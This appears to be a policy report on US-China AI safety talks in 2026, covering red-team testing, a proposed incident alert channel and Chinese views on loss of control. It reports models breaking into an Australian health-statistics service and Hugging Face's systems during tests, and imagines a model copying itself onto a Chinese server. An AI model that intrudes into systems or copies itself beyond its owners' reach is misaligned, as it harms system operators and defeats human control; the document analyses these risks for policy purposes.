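Singer nevertheless proposes starting with testing. Carmakers crash-test their cars before selling them, and he thinks AI systems need a similar basic standard. But AI tests are still immature and mostly lack common standards. Unlike cars, models can also show new abilities after their release, because developers update them and users discover abilities that nobody knew about.

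He suggests that American and Chinese experts discuss how to organise red teams, groups who deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. But he thinks neither side should explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialist knowledge that goes into models in fields such as biology, where it could help someone make a weapon. Since companies know more about their models than officials do, he wants the US government to work with American developers to prepare for the talks, while remembering that they have their own interests.

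Singer has to explain why this would go better than the Geneva talks of May 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail. The Chinese side sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on chips. In his view, the two delegations came to discuss different things. By 2026, however, Chinese researchers had done more work on safety. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the lab's results were similar to his company's.

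That is encouraging evidence that Chinese scientists take the risks seriously, but it is unclear whether the officials negotiating do too. Singer would also reject any deal in which the United States eased its chip export controls in return for Chinese promises on safety, and he considers a general truce in the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable.

Singer's agenda is narrow, but it covers large disasters. He wants both governments to agree that the most extreme risks are real, and then to concentrate on forms of misuse that neither can contain alone. Beijing would have to do more under this plan than under Xiao's small steps. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, is closer to Xiao. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), he thinks cooperation could begin with limited exchanges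 of nonsensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hold back even that.

### Confidence-building measures instead of arms control

All these proposals leave each country free to build whatever AI it likes. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026) points out that the dialogue and the incident channel would not restrain American or Chinese innovation or change the balance of power in AI, and that they have no means of enforcement or verification. She would therefore judge them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, by whether they make an accidental conflict less likely.

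The distinction matters because both governments want the advantages AI could bring. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls for the country to seize "the commanding heights" of science and technology. Both armed forces hope that AI will improve their intelligence, targeting and much of their office work. A treaty that limited AI would require them to give up some of these advantages, while a telephone line would not.

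Lonergan thinks the two governments do share some worries, above all about the role AI systems might play in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In a 2021 official paper on military AI, China listed strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts among the risks. She adds that China sees AI as a possible danger to the regime and the party, a concern that Washington doesn't have in the same form.

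Confidence-building measures demand little, so governments can easily accept them and later drop them. A government that stopped answering the line would break no binding promise. Lonergan's approach therefore works best when both sides gain something from staying in touch. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former officials' argument that the United States gains valuable insight from AI safety talks into China's AI progress, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese delegates who read this argument will probably be careful about what they say.

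### The agreements of May and September 2026

The official talks have mostly followed the narrower agenda. In Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue between the two countries. American and other specialists were more reserved. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum published at Stanford University, describes the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

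Little became public until the summer. According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters reported the planned dialogue on 21 July. Asia Times expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda in September. These subjects are awkward to combine because the two sides might share the danger from frontier models, while on intellectual property each is likely to accuse the other or defend itself.

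On Sunday 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the officials kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. The system would cover AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The experts in their article thought the two countries might cooperate on cybersecurity and crisis management, where both are vulnerable. Bessent said the purpose was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers.

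According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry described the New York meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. It took place during the eighth round, alongside discussions of tariffs and investment. One advantage of this arrangement was that Bessent and He already had a working relationship and met regularly. But trade negotiators routinely exchange concessions, and can easily start treating AI as another thing to trade. They are also unlikely to know how to respond to a model that had broken into a hospital's computer systems.

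Trump and Xi approved the plan later that week in Washington. The White House published its version in *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the night of Friday 25 September, and China's State Council published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which are nearly identical.

| | The White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
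| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Such close agreement is unusual for these two governments and is good evidence that their officials worked out the wording together. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the same content in a few lines and also announces the next round for November.

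The difference in names is probably harmless, since the Trump administration normally uses "SI" for AI in general, but it could still cause trouble in the channel. If an American official took "SI" to mean only the most advanced models, Beijing would treat the failure of an ordinary trading program as an incident for the channel to handle, but Washington would not. The State Council was still writing "AI" the day after the White House announced that the two leaders had chosen "SI".

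Neither text mentions misuse, malfunctions or loss of control, though "risks" could cover all of them. China's separate account of the presidents' conversation is more specific. Lonergan quotes it as calling on the two countries to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and affirming that AI "must be kept under human control". The second phrase could refer to runaway systems, but it comes from Beijing's own account and is not in the wording the two governments share. The agreement therefore allows discussion of loss of control but does not require it.

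The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The summit produced no great breakthrough, but analysts told CBS News that its working groups mattered because they could help keep disputes from escalating.

### Bessent's speech and the November round

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The second aim is close to Xiao's concern about accidents. Bessent also expected the two sides to compare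 how they test advanced models before release, which is close to Singer's proposal. He warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, whose interests he said would not always coincide.

These were American expectations. EconoTimes noted on 17 November that China's public summary of the agreement listed none of these areas of work and that the governments had not yet announced a date for the next exchange.

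Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the November round of the dialogue took place. According to Xinhua, Xi asked for closer communication and coordination on the security risks of AI, and Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. Xinhua's account mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor the incident channel. Bessent described the results of the trip on television the next day. According to AsiaOne, he discussed chips, trade and an understanding on military AI, but did not mention a round of talks.

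Officials may have met without announcing it, the governments may have counted the presidents' own conversation as the exchange, or they may have let the date slip. The atmosphere was mixed in any case. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Trump spoke against global rules for AI at the same gathering in Shenzhen, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

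### One alert, step by step

The governments have said that they want a channel but, as EconoTimes pointed out, they have not publicly explained what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could still mistake a technical event for an attack.

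An incident disclosed by OpenAI shows how an alert might arise. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally, and the incident did not escalate.

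Now suppose an American company's model does the same to a health-statistics service in China's Guangdong province. It is Friday evening in California and Saturday in China. The company's engineers notice six hours later, stop the exercise and find no sign that the model opened any patient's file.

The company tells the US government, and an official has to decide whether this is one of the "serious" incidents Bessent has spoken of. Nobody was hurt, nothing broke and the model has stopped, so the official could reasonably decide that it falls below the threshold. But on Sunday, security staff in Guangdong find traces of a break-in from an American company's computers. They know nothing about an exercise, so to them, an American organisation has broken into a Chinese government system and Washington has kept quiet about it. A low threshold would have prevented this, but it would also produce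 many trivial alerts, which people stop reading.

Suppose instead that the official decides to send the warning. If the channel runs through the people who negotiated it, the message goes from the US Treasury to the office of a vice-premier who deals with trade, where someone on weekend duty must work out which Chinese agency needs it. A military channel would be faster but look more alarming. The two countries would have to choose a channel before the first alert and name people who understand the subject and are on duty at the right hours.

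The official must then decide how much to tell China. Guangdong's engineers need to know how the model got in so they can close the hole. But the model may have used a flaw that American intelligence would like to keep for itself, and a detailed account would show China how capable the model is. A vague warning protects these secrets but gives the engineers little help.

Somebody in Beijing has to decide whether to believe the message. It may be true, or it may be an excuse from a government that has been caught spying. An agreed procedure would help. For example, the side that receives an alert might confirm it within an hour, put its engineers in touch with the other side's, and hold off any retaliation for a day while they compare evidence. Without such a procedure, Beijing can respond however it thinks best, and Washington can't know what to expect.

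Misuse is also hard to fit into the channel. Bessent described it as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models. If criminals in a third country downloaded a Chinese model and used it to attack an American hospital, the Chinese developer might learn of the attack from the news. It is unclear whether either government would then have to warn the other.

### Whether this agenda can reach loss of control

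These measures leave a large gap for anyone who shares the fears that Kelly, Beall and Elmgren took to China. Keeping models away from terrorists does not stop a model from misbehaving inside the company that built it, and tests before release come too late to prevent that. Alerts about ordinary malfunctions rest on the assumption that the owner has already stopped the system or soon will.

The Guangdong case becomes much harder if the model left a working copy of itself on a Chinese server before the engineers stopped it. Washington would then need Beijing's help to find and delete the copy quickly. But the copy is an American frontier model, which Chinese laboratories would very much like to study. A more advanced model would be more dangerous to leave running, but it would also make an American official more reluctant to tell Beijing where it is. A channel designed for misunderstandings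 and cyberattacks would not have prepared either side for that choice.

A narrow agenda might do some harm if leaders came to believe that an alert line and an exchange of testing methods had dealt with the dangers of AI. They would then see less reason to take up the harder subject of loss of control.

Defenders of the narrow agenda reply that governments need to get used to talking about AI before they can talk about the worst case. Kelly and two colleagues from IST argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before a crisis comes (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The Cold War hotline supports their argument, since it proved useful for far more than accidents.

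The reply is convincing for the channel. Competent people at both ends of a line can warn each other about a runaway model as easily as about a hacker, and Xiao's exercises could include a case in which the owner cannot stop the system. The reply is also fairly convincing for testing. A red team that checks whether a model will help make a weapon can also check whether it deceives its testers or resists shutdown, and experts who have compared methods for the first purpose would find it easier to compare methods for the second.

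It is weaker as a prediction of what governments will do. The Geneva talks of 2024 were also meant as a beginning, but two years passed before the presidents agreed to try again. Talks become a habit only if they are held regularly, and nobody outside the two governments can yet tell whether the first meeting under the new schedule took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

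## How Chinese officials and experts see the danger

In Geneva in May 2024, American officials told the Chinese government for the first time that they were worried about runaway AI, and they left disappointed. Chinese leaders and experts have said much more about the danger since then. But some speak with far more authority than others, and the government has so far turned little of what they say into binding rules for AI companies.

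### The Geneva talks

The two delegations met on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed in California that their experts should talk. According to the White House, the American side was led by Tarun Chhabra, Biden's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. The Chinese delegates came from the foreign ministry, the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

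The White House said afterwards that the Americans had talked about using AI for development, stressed that AI systems must be safe and trustworthy, and complained about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". It did not mention loss of control. The best public account of that part of the meeting is in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, a May 2026 Los Angeles Times story for which four attendees spoke to the paper. They said the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to US export controls, which Beijing saw as one more attempt to hold China back.

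The story quotes no Chinese participant, but a newsletter on Chinese policy gives a similar account. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author has taken part in Track II exchanges, describes a meeting in which the Americans concentrated on misuse and the Chinese on American restrictions. Some Americans complained privately that China had sent mostly diplomats and generalists. The list of agencies shows that the science and industry ministries both attended, which makes that complaint a little less convincing, although a ministry can send a generalist.

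The Americans may also have made their task harder when they accused the Chinese government of misusing AI at the same meeting where they asked it to worry about a shared danger. The accusation gave the Chinese delegates some reason to think the rest of the American agenda was aimed at China too.

Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, told the Los Angeles Times that despite the delegates' attitude, Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed convinced in private that such a serious technology required some form of cooperation. But he thought they felt much less urgency than the Americans did and expected the process to take years. By May 2026, he believed they felt more urgency.

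### Why Beijing held back

One reason for the lack of urgency is that the Chinese government has mainly wanted to put AI to work in factories, hospitals and offices, while American companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. In a chapter of Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in Shanghai notes that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. Lu describes a Chinese approach that spreads AI through the whole economy instead of relying on one extremely powerful model.

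An official who thinks this way can easily regard runaway superintelligence as an American problem. If only American companies are trying to build superintelligence, American officials can stop them without Beijing's help.

Some Americans don't believe that China has chosen not to pursue AGI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, told the Los Angeles Times that China had not fallen behind by choice. Chinese laboratories lacked computing power, and some of their leaders had said they might never catch up. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, said that people in the American AI world find it so hard to believe China isn't pursuing AGI that they wonder about a secret programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". Most insiders the newspaper spoke to thought Beijing meant what it said.

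Both sides have a point, because the government and the companies want somewhat different things. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, have both talked publicly about AGI. A country that concentrates on applications still risks losing control of AI. It will have AI agents running more of its ports, power stations and payment systems, so agents can go wrong in more places and do more damage when they do.

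Suspicion of American motives is a separate and probably stronger reason. Sullivan said that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. American chip policy has given them grounds for this. Before, during and after the Geneva talks, the United States restricted China's access to the advanced chips that Chinese companies need to compete. To Beijing, an American offer to slow down the most dangerous AI looks very much like a way to keep China in second place.

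*Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by researchers at Fudan University's centre for AI governance, calls the chip question the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity. Even an apparent American concession worried the researchers. Around the time of the May summit, Washington reportedly allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. But the US government wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, where Chinese officials feared that someone might tamper with them. Nvidia had not delivered any chips when the researchers wrote.

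According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers take this suspicion further and see a historical pattern in which the United States asks for negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is overwhelming. The timing of the Trump administration's change in attitude fits that pattern. The administration showed little interest in AI safety talks for most of its first year, then became keen in the spring of 2026, when several estimates put the best Chinese models only about seven or eight months behind the best American ones.

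The Chinese explanation, that the United States became willing to talk because its lead was shrinking, fits the history before 2026 less well. The Biden administration asked for talks in 2023 and 2024, while it was tightening chip controls and before DeepSeek's progress surprised Washington. The arrival of Mythos, which made American banks suddenly afraid of being hacked, explains the change of mood in 2026 at least as well as the shrinking gap does. Bessent gave the opposite explanation, saying that the United States could talk because it was ahead.

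Geopolitechs makes a more specific version of the charge that is harder to dismiss. If Washington makes American companies submit their strongest models for review before release, the reviews will slow them down and Chinese companies will catch up faster. American officials would then have a commercial reason to want Chinese companies to go through a similar review, whether or not they also had a safety reason. A Chinese negotiator has no way of telling how much each reason matters to them.

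Some Chinese experts fear that joint testing would let American intelligence study China's best companies. Checking a frontier model properly may require access to its training data, code and weights (the numbers that make up the finished model), and these experts would probably refuse inspections of that depth. Others doubt that an American promise would last, because Congress or the next president could abandon it and might then use whatever China had disclosed as evidence against China.

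Chinese experts also ask why the United States should lead the discussion when it has no general federal law on AI. China already makes companies register many AI services with the government. Americans in Track II meetings answer that California has its own law on frontier models and that older laws, such as those on consumer protection, also apply to AI. This is accurate, but a Chinese official can still say that a country so worried about its laboratories should begin by regulating them.

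The Communist Party's concern for its own security affects how Chinese officials understand the danger. Chinese rules single out algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, and Chinese testers of AI models look especially hard for politically sensitive answers. To an official responsible for censorship, a chatbot that discusses forbidden subjects is already out of control. That official and an American safety researcher could agree that AI must stay "controllable" and mean almost entirely different things, since a model that avoids every forbidden subject could still copy itself to another company's servers.

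This concern could still encourage cooperation, because a runaway system could also threaten the party's rule, and the party already has officials who examine AI services before the public can use them.

### What Xi and his officials have said

A Chinese official raised something close to loss of control about ten months before the Geneva talks, where the delegates treated the danger as theoretical. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, includes the statement in its collection *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI was looking for encouraging remarks, so the collection is weak evidence of how common they are. But Zhang's remark does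 show that the idea was respectable enough for a Chinese diplomat to use at the United Nations.

Xi has gone further in 2026. Xiao reports that Xi devoted one of the four parts of his July speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai to safety. He asked countries to set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to prevent "abuses and malicious use", and to make sure that AI always stays under human control. Since he listed misuse and human control separately, he probably meant more by human control than keeping powerful models away from criminals.

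Xi repeated the point at the White House on 24 September, saying that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI's development under human control. Reporters saw the two presidents' remarks that day as the first time they had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to The Business Times' *Under human control* (2026). Xi made the appeal again in Shenzhen in November, two and a half years after Geneva, but Trump sounded unconvinced and warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

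Xi's words matter because Chinese ministries and newspapers follow his positions, and officials can now call for human control without seeming to echo the Americans. However, his words commit him to very little. He can appear responsible to the rest of the world while Trump argues against rules, and he has not said what China would give up. He has also not defined "human control," which could even mean the party's control over technology companies.

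Other officials have been just as general. Before the May summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said the two countries should race each other to the top on safety and "check brakes before setting off". *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, listed AI safety and climate change as challenges both countries face. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* takes these remarks as a sign that Beijing might discuss a wider range of safety issues than those Bessent raised, which mainly concerned terrorists and other non-state actors.

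Beijing could have asked to discuss loss of control in its dialogue with the United States, but no official Chinese proposal on the subject is publicly known. Xiao, who generally defends China's record on AI safety, complains that by September 2026 the government had still not published a clear agenda or specific aims for the dialogue, and had left the United States to propose most of the subjects. Chinese diplomats often avoid committing themselves in public, so they may have had a private agenda.

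The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that Beijing supported the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country in international work on AI safety, mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions. Its researchers accepted that Chinese leaders had shown some concern about safety, but thought that economic growth through AI came first. They reached this judgement in June 2025, before Mythos and before Xi's speeches of 2026, so it may now be somewhat too harsh.

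### Advisers and scholars

People outside the government, including researchers at state think tanks, university professors and retired diplomats, have been much more explicit about the danger. Their views help shape the debate inside China but are not official policy.

The clearest statement of the danger came from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), one of the country's oldest and most respected foreign-policy think tanks. On 13 May 2026, the day Trump's visit to Beijing began, its researchers published an essay on how China and the United States could live with each other. They warned that losing control of AI could cause security problems in the nuclear, biological, financial, information and social spheres. They argued that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and influence to bring other countries into an effective system for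 governing AI.

This is very close to the shared-threat argument and far from calling the subject academic, but AI was one of many topics in the essay. America specialists at CICIR wrote *The Great Changes in the World* (2026) to find a stable basis for relations between the two countries, and it opens with a quotation from Xi about cooperation. Its evidence on AI comes from the International AI Safety Report, by an international group of scientists, and from Mythos, an American model. The essay is good evidence that a leading think tank thought loss of control was a suitable subject to raise during a presidential visit, but weaker evidence that Chinese security officials have studied the problem and come to fear it.

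A few weeks later, a colleague at the same institute stressed a different worry. *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) warns that breakthroughs like Mythos put too much power in the hands of a few technology giants and could intensify competition between countries. Both concerns are reasonable, but someone who fears loss of control wants Anthropic to supervise Mythos closely, while someone who fears concentrated power may object to Anthropic having it at all.

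Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister who founded Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, she argued in *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together* (Fu, 2025) that the two countries would find a way to keep AI under control if they could work together, though she admitted in Paris that few people saw much promise in such cooperation. She urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI at the Munich Security Conference a year later. Fu knows how Chinese diplomacy works and presumably would not contradict it abroad, but she no longer holds office and cannot say what Beijing would accept.

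Cai Cuihong of Fudan University comes closest to saying what it might accept. She set out three conditions for cooperation on the second day of the May summit:

- **Reciprocity.** The two sides would exchange methods for testing models and reporting accidents. China would not accept a passive place in a system of reviews that the United States had designed alone.
- **Limited scope.** Talks would deal with high-risk subjects, which for Cai include loss of control in autonomous systems as well as cyberattacks, fraud and nuclear command. Neither side should use safety as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or the movement of researchers.
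- **Openness.** The two countries should not turn AI governance into a private club, and developing countries must have a part in it.

The first condition is easy to meet for an exchange of methods but very hard for inspections, because the two countries' laboratories are not equally advanced and each side would suspect the other of learning more. The second would let the two governments discuss runaway AI if the United States did not use the discussion to justify new export controls. Washington has so far refused to include chips in a bargain over safety, so this condition could hinder even a modest agenda.

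The third condition reflects official policy. Beijing prefers to work through the United Nations and presents itself as a voice for developing countries, and a deal with Washington alone could damage that image. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework with broad consensus, which would be a slow way to deal with an urgent danger. But the two governments agreed on their own incident channel in September 2026, so the condition evidently does not rule out practical bilateral steps.

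Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua puts loss of control over advanced systems first among the technical risks that the two countries share. He thinks this could help each country see the other as facing the same risks and not only as a competitor. On the day Xi visited the White House, the state newspaper China Daily printed Sun's view that the shared risks include losing control of AI agents. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), he suggested deciding which departments are responsible, which incidents each side must report and how often officials should meet technical experts. The newspaper's English edition is mostly for foreigners, but its editors are unlikely to have printed this if the subject were unwelcome.

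Xiao, who has spent years in meetings with Americans who work on AI safety, says many Chinese and American experts have similar concerns about where AI is heading. The Chinese experts who attend such meetings are probably more worried than those who don't. Geopolitechs gives a different account of the same kind of meeting, in which Chinese officials and people from industry talked mostly about chips, content rules and copyright, while the Americans talked about models that might learn to deceive people.

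### Scientists and companies

Chinese scientists discussed extreme risks before most Chinese officials did, and some have signed international statements about them. Fu said in Paris that the country's scientific community was broadly aligned with its foreign colleagues on AI safety, according to CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is a prominent example. He and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference in November 2025 that listed human survival among the things that rapidly advancing AI could put at risk.

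China's lead AI regulator organises that conference. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, about 40 contributors to the report, from Chinese and international institutions, proposed managing the risks of frontier models through the United Nations. The regulator gave scientists a prominent place to warn about extinction, but this does not mean it adopted their warning. Because the report had both foreign and Chinese authors, it cannot show what most Chinese scientists think.

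Some scientists also help shape the rules. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Lab, became chair of a new group on AI safety in TC260, the committee that writes many of China's standards for cybersecurity and AI. At its first meeting, on 31 March 2026, he asked members to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to accept each other's test results. According to AI Safety in China, his vice-chairs come from state bodies that include a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so the group also includes officials concerned with crime and public order.

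Chinese companies are harder to judge. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed the AI companies' safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, although the Chinese government did not join the governments' statement. The heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai have spoken in favour of AGI as well as safety evaluation and responsible deployment. A company that has promised its investors a very powerful system has good reason to say that the system will be safe, and American companies say much the same. Chinese developers' public statements show that they know about the danger, but not how much time or money they would spend on preventing it.

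Xiao mentions a more practical contribution by an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which helped to contain an OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Xiao sees the incident as an example of how useful international cooperation can be when AI fails unexpectedly. But the people who used the model did not need an agreement with Beijing or Z.ai, so strictly speaking the incident shows how useful a freely available Chinese model can be.

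### What Chinese documents say at home

Speeches at the White House and in Munich are meant for foreigners. To find out what each country says to its own people, Siddiqui and colleagues read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in their original languages. Most were government policies, standards, company white papers and papers released with new models. The researchers excluded international declarations and think-tank reports.

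The researchers read the documents line by line and picked out 430 passages, 241 of them Chinese, which they sorted by type of risk or regulation. Two of them then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject and settled any differences by discussion. They rated agreement as strong if nearly all the material pointed the same way, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of it diverged. They did not formally measure how consistently different readers sorted the passages, so the ratings are informed judgements rather than precise measurements.

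Only two risks received the "strong" rating: unreliable systems, and systems that give users too little information about how they work. The "moderate" risks included "dangerous capabilities", a category that covers loss of control and several quite different dangers. The two countries were much closer on some of these than on others.

| Capability | In the American documents | In the Chinese documents |
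|---|---|---|
| Helping to make chemical or biological weapons | Frequent concern | Some concern, often as a kind of dangerous content |
| Cyberattacks | Concern, including about helping rival countries | Some concern, for example about AI writing malicious software |
| Mass persuasion | Widespread concern, mainly among companies | Little recognition |
| Autonomy, self-copying and escaping human control | Widely discussed | Some evidence of concern |

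The "moderate" rating makes agreement on loss of control look greater than it was. Siddiqui and colleagues say that Americans discussed autonomy and self-copying far more. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked think tank, tested whether models would give out information on hazardous chemicals, but it classed this as illegal content, near gambling and pornography. Americans asked whether a model would make it easier to build a weapon than it already was. TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one version of its safety standard in 2024 and removed the mention from a later draft.

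The study has dated quickly because it uses documents collected a month before the Geneva talks and relies heavily on a Biden executive order that Trump has since revoked. The American and Chinese documents are also hard to compare directly, since three of the American ones came from companies, compared with 13 of the Chinese ones. But the timing makes the study useful for understanding the Geneva talks, because the Chinese delegates who found runaway AI theoretical came from a government whose documents had hardly discussed it.

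The paper recommended that the two governments discuss testing for dangerous capabilities and keeping powerful models from terrorists, and leave newer ideas, such as using AI to supervise AI, to Track II meetings. It did not propose starting with loss of control. Judging by the documents, that was sensible, because officials would have had much more to say to each other about stolen models.

### What Chinese rules require

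Loss of control now gets more attention in Chinese documents. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, made preventing it a general principle, and version 3.0 followed in September 2026, shortly before Xi travelled to Washington. That month, AI Safety in China reported that the country's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to biological risks from AI. These statements from official bodies to Chinese companies are better evidence of concern than a speech abroad.

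But the frameworks are guidance on which risks companies and officials should consider, and a company can ignore them without breaking the law. China's legal requirements are mostly older and concern other things. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the internet regulator and submit a security assessment. A standard on machine learning calls for providers to attack their own systems to find weaknesses. A company could do all of this without checking whether its model would try to avoid being switched off.

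When China revised its Cybersecurity Law in 2025, legislators added provisions on AI but no new binding duties for developers, according to AI Safety in China. TC260's guidelines on AI emergencies, from 22 September 2025, explain how to classify an incident, assess its severity and respond. They do not explicitly cover frontier risks, although officials could later use the same procedures for a runaway model. Two groups of Chinese legal scholars have drafted more ambitious AI laws, one of which would create a national AI authority, but the government has preferred to add AI provisions to existing laws.

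China's lack of a rule requiring companies to test for loss of control does not mean Beijing is insincere about the danger. The United States has no general federal law requiring such tests either, and governments often discuss a risk for years before they regulate it. Chinese regulators already review AI services, so if Beijing decides to act, they could add a test for self-copying or deception more quickly than Congress could pass a law.

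Open models would be a harder test of Beijing's priorities. Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models, which wins them users around the world and supports China's claim to be helping poorer countries. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot correct their copies or shut them down. A government that put loss of control first would probably want to stop companies from releasing the most capable models this way. Cai wants to protect open-source models from that kind of restriction, and Zhou Bo, a colleague of Xiao and Sun at Tsinghua, praises China's emphasis on them. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in September 2026, which suggests that at least one company has begun to be more careful about releasing models.

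## The American case that Beijing will not treat the danger as common

Xi called for human control of AI at the White House in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen in November. Some American specialists on China doubt he would give up anything to achieve it. They expect Beijing to use talks on AI safety to obtain chips, information or time to catch up, whatever Chinese leaders privately think of the danger.

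### Doubting Beijing and doubting the danger

Chris McGuire led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published shortly before the May 2026 summit, he accepts that a terrorist who used AI to make a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe in both countries, and that dealing with such risks will eventually take cooperation. But he thinks Beijing fears falling further behind the United States much more than it fears what terrorists might do with a model, and that it therefore will not negotiate in good faith. He does not discuss runaway AI, though his doubts about Beijing would apply to talks on that too.

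The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, similarly doubts that Beijing's language on AI safety is sincere. It wants foreigners to judge China by the safety failures it has left unresolved, yet it calls international cooperation "a must".

Trump has sometimes doubted the danger itself. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI companies should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. When reporters asked Trump about this the next day, he replied that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also called attempts to limit AI part of a "sick conspiracy" and described himself as the only guardrail the technology needs (The Irish Times, 2026, *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence*).

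Trump was milder in Shenzhen two months later, where he said AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that people had to manage very carefully (IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026)). Others in his administration seem to take the danger more seriously. Mark Beall, one of the three Americans who went to China in April, wrote in Townhall (2026) that Bessent had named runaway AI as one of two key risks that needed the leaders' attention.

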